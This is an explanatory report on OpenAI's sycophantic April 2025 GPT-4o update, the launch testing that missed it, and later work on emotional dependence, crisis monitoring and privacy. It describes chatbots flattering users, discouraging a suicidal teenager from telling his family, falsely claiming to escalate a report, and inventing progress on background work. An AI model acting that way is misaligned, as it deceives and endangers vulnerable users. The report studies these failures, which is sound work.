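Suppose a user with no savings wants to quit work and open a café. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected user ratings. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of *w*, the total reward is (1 − *w*) × primary + *w* × rating. With *w* at 0.2, the frank reply gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. With *w* at 0.3, the flattering reply does, 0.69 to 0.68. Above a weight of about 0.29, the training favours flattery in similar cases.

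The same arithmetic shows why testing each change separately may not be enough. If one adjustment gives ratings a weight of 0.2 and another adds 0.1 through a signal with the same bias, the frank reply wins under either adjustment alone but loses when engineers combine them. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that each looked beneficial had similarly combined to make the model sycophantic. The update also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

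Ratings favour flattery partly because people give them before they know how the advice turns out. A user who is told that opening a café is a brilliant idea can press the thumbs-up button months before the café fails. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI accepted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Mark Chen, its research chief, gave a similar account in the company's podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). He explained that training a model to earn more thumbs-ups can make it sycophantic if this signal is not properly balanced with others.

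This also undermined the A/B test, which used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, because a model that had learned to win approval was likely to get good ratings. Including more users in the trial would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version, but would not have revealed whether they liked it for a bad reason.

### Why no launch test tracked sycophancy

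OpenAI had known about sycophancy for some time. In the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic and, as Georgetown Law notes, to give constructive criticism when users asked for comments on their work. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and researchers were studying emotional reliance and how chatbots mirror users. None of this research had become part of the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on sycophancy tests but had not finished them.

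A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so a lack of known methods does not explain the delay. An existing test might still have missed part of the April problem. Researchers often check whether a model changes its answer to match a user's stated opinion, and a model can pass that check while praising a terrible business plan. But OpenAI could have written test prompts about business plans too.

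OpenAI's priorities seem a better explanation. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A rule in the Model Spec also had no effect on a launch until someone turned it into a test and gave the result some weight in the launch decision.

Georgetown Law describes the episode as part of a longer decline in OpenAI's safety work, citing departures of safety researchers and a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The departures and cuts may have contributed. More days spent on the existing tests would not have produced a sycophancy score, though more staff time might have helped OpenAI finish the missing sycophancy test.

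### Good numbers against testers' unease

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI first selected a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested them on some of its users. The clear winner was a version called HH internally. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off, and that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

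OpenAI describes a milder warning. The company acknowledges that some testers found the model slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed flattery on Slack without recording it as a test finding. The difference matters because it is a bigger mistake for managers to overrule a specific warning about something their own rules discourage than to overrule a vague impression. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth, since some of the employees spoke anonymously, all of them spoke with hindsight, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague.

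Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who approved it. Georgetown Law still listed this as an open question in July 2025.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching. The update had passed its safety tests, its offline results looked good, and the users who tried it liked it. If a company stops a release whenever a tester is uneasy, it may never improve anything. OpenAI also expected to learn quickly from real use. Chen argued on the podcast that internal debate can't replace letting people use a model, and that a company can revert a change that goes wrong. He added that only a small fraction of heavy users had complained about the sycophancy, and that OpenAI had responded early.

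Even without hindsight, the case for postponing HH was better than the case for releasing it. The testers were worried about how the chatbot won people's approval, and the A/B test could show only that people approved. OpenAI could have checked the testers' concern in a few days by writing several hundred prompts about bad plans and risky choices, then grading the replies from HH and the previous version. Because the fault was common, a small test would probably have found it. The company regarded the update as subtle, so a short delay would have done it little harm, while a mistake would reach some 500 million weekly users. A rollback cannot undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. Cancelling HH on the testers' word alone would have been harder to justify than postponing it.

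OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". For Willison, the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

The return rate that favoured HH was hard to interpret, like the one in the evening check-in example, because flattery can bring people back as well as value. Turley said on the podcast that OpenAI did not try to maximise time spent in ChatGPT, but did care whether people came back months later, because this was a sign of value.

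### The restored version

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described it as more balanced. GG was sycophantic too, and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

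A/B tests normally compare a new version with the one in use. If this test did so, it compared HH with GG, which was already too flattering. GG had been in use for a month without provoking a similar backlash. Users may complain about a sudden change but get used to a milder version of the same fault. During that spring and summer, some people had mental health crises in long conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o remained the default model until August 2025, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

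### Which promises OpenAI kept

On 29 April, OpenAI promised to steer its models away from sycophancy in training, let more users test them before release and offer a choice of personalities. Three days later, it added several changes to the launch process:

- It would include sycophancy tests in the process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
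- It would give more weight to spot checks and, in some cases, add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteered to try a model early.
- It would measure how well models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI reported results from the promised sycophancy test in August 2025 in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests. It graded replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could draw a sycophantic answer. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users. This time, the company used live trials to measure sycophancy as well as the model's popularity. The comparison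 was with a later GPT-4o, so it does not show how sycophantic HH had been.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a sceptical commentary on the release, warns that this may teach a model to flatter people in ways they do not notice. If the grader misses subtle flattery, the score will improve while some of the problem remains. The commentary still calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement.

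According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), notes on a podcast interview, OpenAI now measures sycophancy with every model release. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, includes mental health but not sycophancy. The card also reports scores for emotional reliance, a related problem. Unless OpenAI regularly publishes a sycophancy score, outsiders can't follow the trend from one model to the next.

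The test of adherence to the Model Spec took almost a year. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, and the newer models on 80% to 89%. The prompts cover personality and tone, but there are fewer than three per point on average, so the test could easily miss a moderate increase in one kind of behaviour. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that it gives a low-resolution picture, and that some improvement was to be expected because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

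Outside researchers have tried to do this checking themselves. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the April update as a reason for third-party audits. In its method, one model writes prompts for each statement in a company's specification, the model under test replies, and a judge model grades the replies. The study focuses on cases where a company's model judges its own replies. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that some violations are hard to notice from outside, since users may not realise they have been manipulated.

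OpenAI's pre-release safety reviews now include the replay method that Williams and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that findings from this method have already informed launch decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company used it to forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged this rate still low enough to release the model.

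OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. The company now announces small changes of tone in its release notes, and it listed known limitations for a June 2025 update to voice conversations. The notes for the 2026 updates to its fast "Instant" models describe improvements but no limitations. Users can choose among several personalities, as promised, but the release notes up to August 2026 do not mention an opt-in alpha phase.

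It is hardest to check whether behaviour problems now block launches, because companies rarely announce releases they have stopped. Some problems have still reached users. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The update was meant only to improve the length of replies. In March 2026, the company adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage people to continue a conversation.

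Tests also conflicted before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the model's replies broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the results differed.

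As with HH, a live trial outweighed a warning from another test. The 2026 decision is easier to defend because its trial tested for the harm itself, while the HH trial mainly measured whether users were pleased. But the system card does not give the size of the 2026 trial, so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase in harmful replies it could have missed.

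## Emotional dependence and mental distress among ChatGPT users

Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update within days. Dependence and delusions develop more slowly and mostly in private, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet looking for them. Its staff had argued about the risk since 2020. OpenAI began its first study of it in autumn 2024, after a new voice mode had reached users. It did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025.

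### The Replika debate

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave outside developers access to its language model. One was the maker of Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. The app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, said that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

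Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and some colleagues argued that letting Replika use the model was risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

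The ban covered sexual content, but a chatbot that writes nothing erotic can still become someone's only confidant. Krueger saw the danger in training chatbots to keep people coming back, and she later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not seen this behaviour before. Krueger and Kwon may both be right, because staff had foreseen that lonely people would depend on a warm chatbot, but the published account of the Replika debate does not mention a general assistant drawing people into delusions.

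### From voice-mode testers to a study with MIT

The subject came up again in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated an "advanced voice mode" that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during a livestream that the company cut the sound. Outside red teamers who tested it early thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. Their attachment was striking because they were there to look for faults, though a handful of remarks could not show how common it would be among users.

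OpenAI had no established method for following up such a sign. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups that Google researchers held in late 2023 with 30 American technology workers, from engineers to policy and communications staff. It concludes that the industry had no accepted standards for identifying and reducing the hazards of humanlike AI, so workers relied on what they knew from their own jobs. Only four of the 30 worked on training models, so the study is better evidence about the industry in general than about the leading AI companies. But one of the researchers on OpenAI's first attempt to study its users' attachment similarly described it as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

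For that attempt, OpenAI's safety researchers joined a team at the MIT Media Lab that specialised in how people interact with computers. They studied existing ChatGPT users and ran an experiment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers both parts, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the experiment.

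In November 2024, the researchers offered an 11-question survey to a random sample of voice mode users and to "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. They received 4,076 replies. In both groups, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. Power users were slightly more likely to hold these views, and slightly more distressed when the chatbot's voice or personality changed. The replies may not represent voice users in general, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones.

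The team also studied people's behavior by running 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, which no human read. Each classifier instructs a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers, for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, ran first. The other 20 ran only on conversations that had triggered a related broad one, which saved a lot of computing. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users hardly ever triggered a given classifier, so an average across all users would have hidden the people who triggered them often. In the top tenth, the emotional signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

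For the experiment, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

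On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. The more engaging voice did not make people more dependent than text did. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

### What the link with heavy use cannot prove

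The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond the daily minimum. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Long hours with a chatbot may leave less time for friends, but people who are already isolated may also turn to the chatbot more, or something else may cause both. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might well feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if using the chatbot had made her lonelier.

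Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start. This helps account for differences that existed before the study, but not for events during it, such as a break-up in week two. Phang and colleagues found that participants with less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot longer, which fits the idea that isolation leads to use, though the correlation was weak (−0.09). The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was stronger (−0.22), but differences in time still accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

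Users' choice between voice and text can mislead researchers about the effects of each. In ordinary use, most of the study's emotional classifiers activated 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the experiment, where people could not choose, the team found no clear evidence that a humanlike voice draws out emotion, and text conversations were often the more emotional ones. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to pick voice mode. People in distress may pick long sessions in the same way.

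The comparison between voice and text may also understate the harms of voice. After the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people with either voice did better than people with text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. But the voices led people to talk longer, an average of 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The adjustment therefore leaves out any harm that a voice causes by keeping people talking, which is one of the harms a company would most want to know about.

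The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the approach of the holidays could explain the small average changes. Most recruits did not finish, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. Even the heaviest use was fairly light. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of 27.7, whereas some people who later had crises talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The trial ended before OpenAI released the more flattering versions of ChatGPT in spring 2025.

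To test whether time spent with a chatbot causes harm, researchers could recruit volunteers who already use one heavily, cap daily use for some of them, and see whether that group's social life recovers compared with the rest. This is easier to justify than asking people to spend hours a day with something that may hurt them. A company does not need to wait for the result before examining its heaviest users' conversations. The correlation is reason enough to do so, because a bad reply is more likely to do serious harm in those conversations than in the average one, whether the chatbot makes people unwell or unwell people seek it out.

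### Why OpenAI's investigators missed distress

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025, an investigations team at OpenAI was searching for abuse of ChatGPT, such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The team was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

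These priorities made sense for a team that had inherited the methods of social media. People who run fraud and influence operations usually need several accounts, repeat themselves and leave traces that investigators can connect. Investigators can also match known child abuse images against shared lists, and they can close the accounts of the culprits they find. These methods don't help with a sincere user who has one account, breaks no rule and enjoys the conversation. Each message may look harmless, so investigators would need to see how the user's beliefs change over several weeks, and closing the account could make things worse.

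The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, started using the chatbot for schoolwork in 2024. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Cases collected by journalists can't show how often these crises happen or what would have happened without the chatbot, but they do show that a search for distress among users would have found some.

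By late 2024, OpenAI and MIT could already detect dependence and vulnerability to some degree, using classifiers whose prompts they later published. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in May 2025 believing that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks recovered and tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT assured him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. So the detection tools were not part of a working process that would have led someone at OpenAI to act.

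### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first figures on how many users were affected. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians to define what to look for, including how healthy use differs from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

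| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, which the user figure leaves out.

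These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. The figures also miss some people at risk, since a person can depend on ChatGPT without writing anything that reveals it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since some studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with the 0.07%, because it covers everyone who might be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, while the 0.07% covers only those who show signs of an emergency in one week. The total over a year would stay near 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but it would be many times higher if different people did.

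OpenAI called the numbers its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. It did not publish margins of error. Because these cases are so rare, small detection errors can greatly change the estimates. If the detection system wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users and OpenAI did not correct for this, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.07%.

OpenAI also compared the chatbot's replies after an update of 3 October with those of the GPT-5 version of 15 August. In real traffic, the update cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's rules by an estimated 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the August version complied with the rules 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. For emotional reliance, the scores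 were 50% and 97%. OpenAI had chosen cases that were likely to go wrong, so the low scores don't show how the model performs in ordinary conversations. The August version had passed its launch review two months before the update, but that review had no equivalent test.

Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies saw a smaller improvement. They judged 39% to 52% fewer replies undesirable from the new model than from GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is an older model, these figures are not directly comparable with the automated ones. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested GPT-5 with the advocacy group Common Sense Media also found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

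OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. It created one test set for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and another for users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. It did not say what score would stop a release.

### How many users a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model doubles the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, from 0.07% to 0.14%. It gives the new model to one group and keeps another on the old one. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real doubling four times out of five, and test at the 5% level, which means that it would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if nothing had changed. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

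*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With 0.0007 and 0.0014, the formula gives about 34,000 users per group. At these rates, the old model's group would contain about 24 affected people and the new model's group about 47.

The trial with MIT was much too small to detect rare emergencies, and it was not designed to. If 0.07% of people show signs of such an emergency in a given week, there is about an even chance that none of the trial's 981 participants would show them that week.

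The figure of 34,000 assumes that the company classifies every user correctly. A real trial of this size depends on a classifier that makes errors. If it caught 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then among a million users it would catch 630 of the 700 who are affected and also flag 9,993 of the 999,300 who are not. Only about 6% of those 10,623 flags would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements, comparing them to medical tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

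If the true rate doubles in the trial, the share of users the classifier flags rises only from 1.06% to 1.12%, because nearly all the flags in both groups are false alarms. The company now needs about 440,000 users per group to detect a doubling, and even more to detect a smaller increase.

| True rise in affected users | Users per group, perfect detection | Users per group, with this classifier |
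|---|---|---|
| 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 | 440,000 |
| 0.07% to 0.105% | 112,000 | 1.7 million |
| 0.07% to 0.084% | 620,000 | 10.7 million |

The one-fifth rise in the last row would mean 112,000 more people a week across 800 million users.

A second check makes the classifier's flags much more reliable. If the company sends every flagged conversation to another reviewer, human or automated, who is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 567 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, so 85% of the flags are correct. However, the two checks together miss 133 of the 700 affected people. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, both may wrongly flag a novelist's convincing monologue for a manic character.

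OpenAI could run trials of any of these sizes. Even with 440,000 people in each group, a trial would involve little more than a tenth of a per cent of its users. A start-up with 100,000 users can't detect a doubling with this classifier even if it enrols everyone, so it has to rely on other companies' findings and on cautious design.

### Harms that take months

Adding people to a trial makes its results more precise, but only for the period the trial covers. Suppose one in 200 users becomes dependent on a new model, but only after about ten weeks of daily conversation. In a two-week trial, both groups will show almost no new cases, whether they contain ten thousand people or ten million. The company will get a very precise, correct estimate that the new model makes no difference in the first two weeks, but this estimate will be useless for predicting what happens in the tenth.

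Phang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in emotional wellbeing to show up. Brooks's delusion lasted about that long, and Raine had used ChatGPT for months before he talked to it about suicide. A trust and safety team cannot observe such a process from beginning to end in a launch review that takes a few weeks.

One remedy is to keep a small group of users on the old model for six months after launch and compare them with everyone else. But companies now replace their models every few months or even weeks, so the people in the trial may have used three different chatbots by the time a difference appears. People also leave, and those who stay are often the most attached. Phang and colleagues believe users should know about and consent to experiments on their emotional wellbeing, but ordinary A/B tests require neither.

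Companies can also look for possible early signs of harm, such as rising late-night use, fewer mentions of friends, or a growing share of conversations about the chatbot itself. An early sign is useful only if someone has shown that it predicts later harm. Phang and colleagues found that their classifiers agreed to some extent with what people said about themselves in the survey, but they list as an open question whether any measure based on single conversations can predict the long-term effect on a user.

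### Monitoring and the people who do it

Monitoring after release matters more for these harms than for most risks in a launch review, because so much of the harm appears late. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described a "small team" that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might tell the police about an imminent threat. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a dangerous answer many messages later.

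By April 2026, OpenAI had a more systematic process for reviewing conversations. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag conversations, trained reviewers who read them in context, and further investigation of the most serious cases. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert about signs of acute distress, and OpenAI was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. The document is mainly about violence, and OpenAI usually responds to a violation with a ban. The company did not disclose how many reviewers it had, how many conversations were flagged, or how much time passed between a flag and a human decision.

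The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing material. A woman called Sarah in the report used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

A small group of reviewers would fall behind. The classifier in the example above would flag about 8.5 million of 800 million users every week. If each case took five minutes to review, the company would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. Even if the classifier made no mistakes and flagged only the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would need more than 1,100. Any company of this size therefore has to let software make most of the decisions and have people review only a selection of cases. The important choice is how severe a case must look before a person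 reads it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated severity.

Tests by outsiders suggest that this threshold is still too high, or that the system is too slow. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) described an experiment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent's. One, posing as a 13-year-old, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Another conversation, about suicide, lasted 30 minutes, and others about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder went on for an hour. No parent received an alert, although these conversations were long and explicit, the kind of case for which OpenAI had introduced the alerts. A few staged conversations cannot establish how often alerts fail, however, and OpenAI has reason to avoid alarming parents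 over every dark remark.

OpenAI has also tried to make the chatbot itself better at noticing gradual change. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the chatbot can use in a later conversation. OpenAI creates them only in rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time. In its tests with the default model of the time, safe replies across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 39% improvement could take a model from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries address the multi-day blind spot that the eating-disorder example exposed in the evening check-in, but they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not slowly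 growing dependence or delusions without a threat of violence.

### Searching for problems nobody has named

All of this monitoring covers harms that OpenAI has already defined, so a team relying on it in early 2025 would still have missed any others. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt at a more open-ended search. A reasoning model reads past conversations, picks out those in which the user's mood gets worse, and considers whether ChatGPT caused this. It then scores the problem's severity from 0 to 7 and groups similar cases. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

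Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a chatbot promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and kept inventing progress reports while the user waited for hours. The method can find such problems even if no launch test anticipated them. When Sheahan compared models' verdicts with those of human experts, newer models did better than older ones.

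Because the method starts from users who become unhappy, it can miss emotional dependence in people whom flattery keeps happy. Brooks would have seemed delighted for much of the month in which he believed he was saving the world, and someone who is gradually giving up his friends for a chatbot may sound more content every week. Sheahan reports that the models sometimes find problems that users had not noticed, but they find them in conversations where the user has already become unhappy. To catch the happier cases, OpenAI would need a second starting point, such as a sharp rise in the time someone spends with ChatGPT or increasingly grand claims about himself.

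### The privacy cost

People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and crimes partly because they think nobody is reading, and better monitoring makes that less true. OpenAI's research with MIT showed one way to limit the loss of privacy, by having classifiers label ordinary users' conversations without any person seeing them. Phang and colleagues point out that this also limited what they could learn. A classifier can flag signs of dependence in a conversation, but someone has to read a few such conversations to find out whether the labels are right and what the chatbot did wrong.

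OpenAI has people read many conversations that are not safety cases. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users knew people were reading them. Part of the contractors' job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human, so some of the reading benefits users even though it invades their privacy.

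There is also a safety argument for restraint in reviewing and reporting conversations. If people in trouble believe that a frank message could bring a stranger, a parent or the police into their lives, some will stop writing such messages, and the chatbot won't be able to suggest help. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling users plainly when people may read their conversations, and by keeping the reviewers who look for danger separate from those who improve the product. It could also publish how many conversations its reviewers read and how many flags were correct. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot judge whether the loss of privacy makes users much safer.

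## OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations in ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults starting in December. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people were emotionally attached to the chatbot. OpenAI delayed the erotica feature twice and shelved it in March 2026. As of September 2026, the feature had no launch date.

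### From announcement to shelving

OpenAI had already begun to relax its rules on sexual content. According to Fortune (2025), it changed the Model Spec in February 2025 to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, and described this as a move away from "AI paternalism". Altman still seemed wary that August. When an interviewer asked him for a decision that was good for the world but bad for OpenAI's growth, he said the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT (Roytburg, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*, 2025).

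The company also knew how such a product could go wrong. Steven Adler led its product safety team in 2021. In an essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he describes how players of a text adventure built on OpenAI's model drifted into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Both the players and the AI initiated these fantasies.

Altman's post in October 2025 surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight outside specialists in subjects such as psychology and child development. The council had met OpenAI's staff in person the week before, but the company's account of that meeting does not mention erotica.

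In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan and made clear that it would go ahead whatever the members thought. They unanimously objected, arguing that erotic conversations could make people unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access them. One member warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

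By then the launch had slipped to the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI postponed it again in early March, saying that other work mattered to more users but that the feature was still coming. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had put it on hold indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

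### The case for letting adults choose

Altman argued that adults should be free to use AI as they like. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he compared the feature to R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The company would still refuse content that harms other people and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. It planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video.

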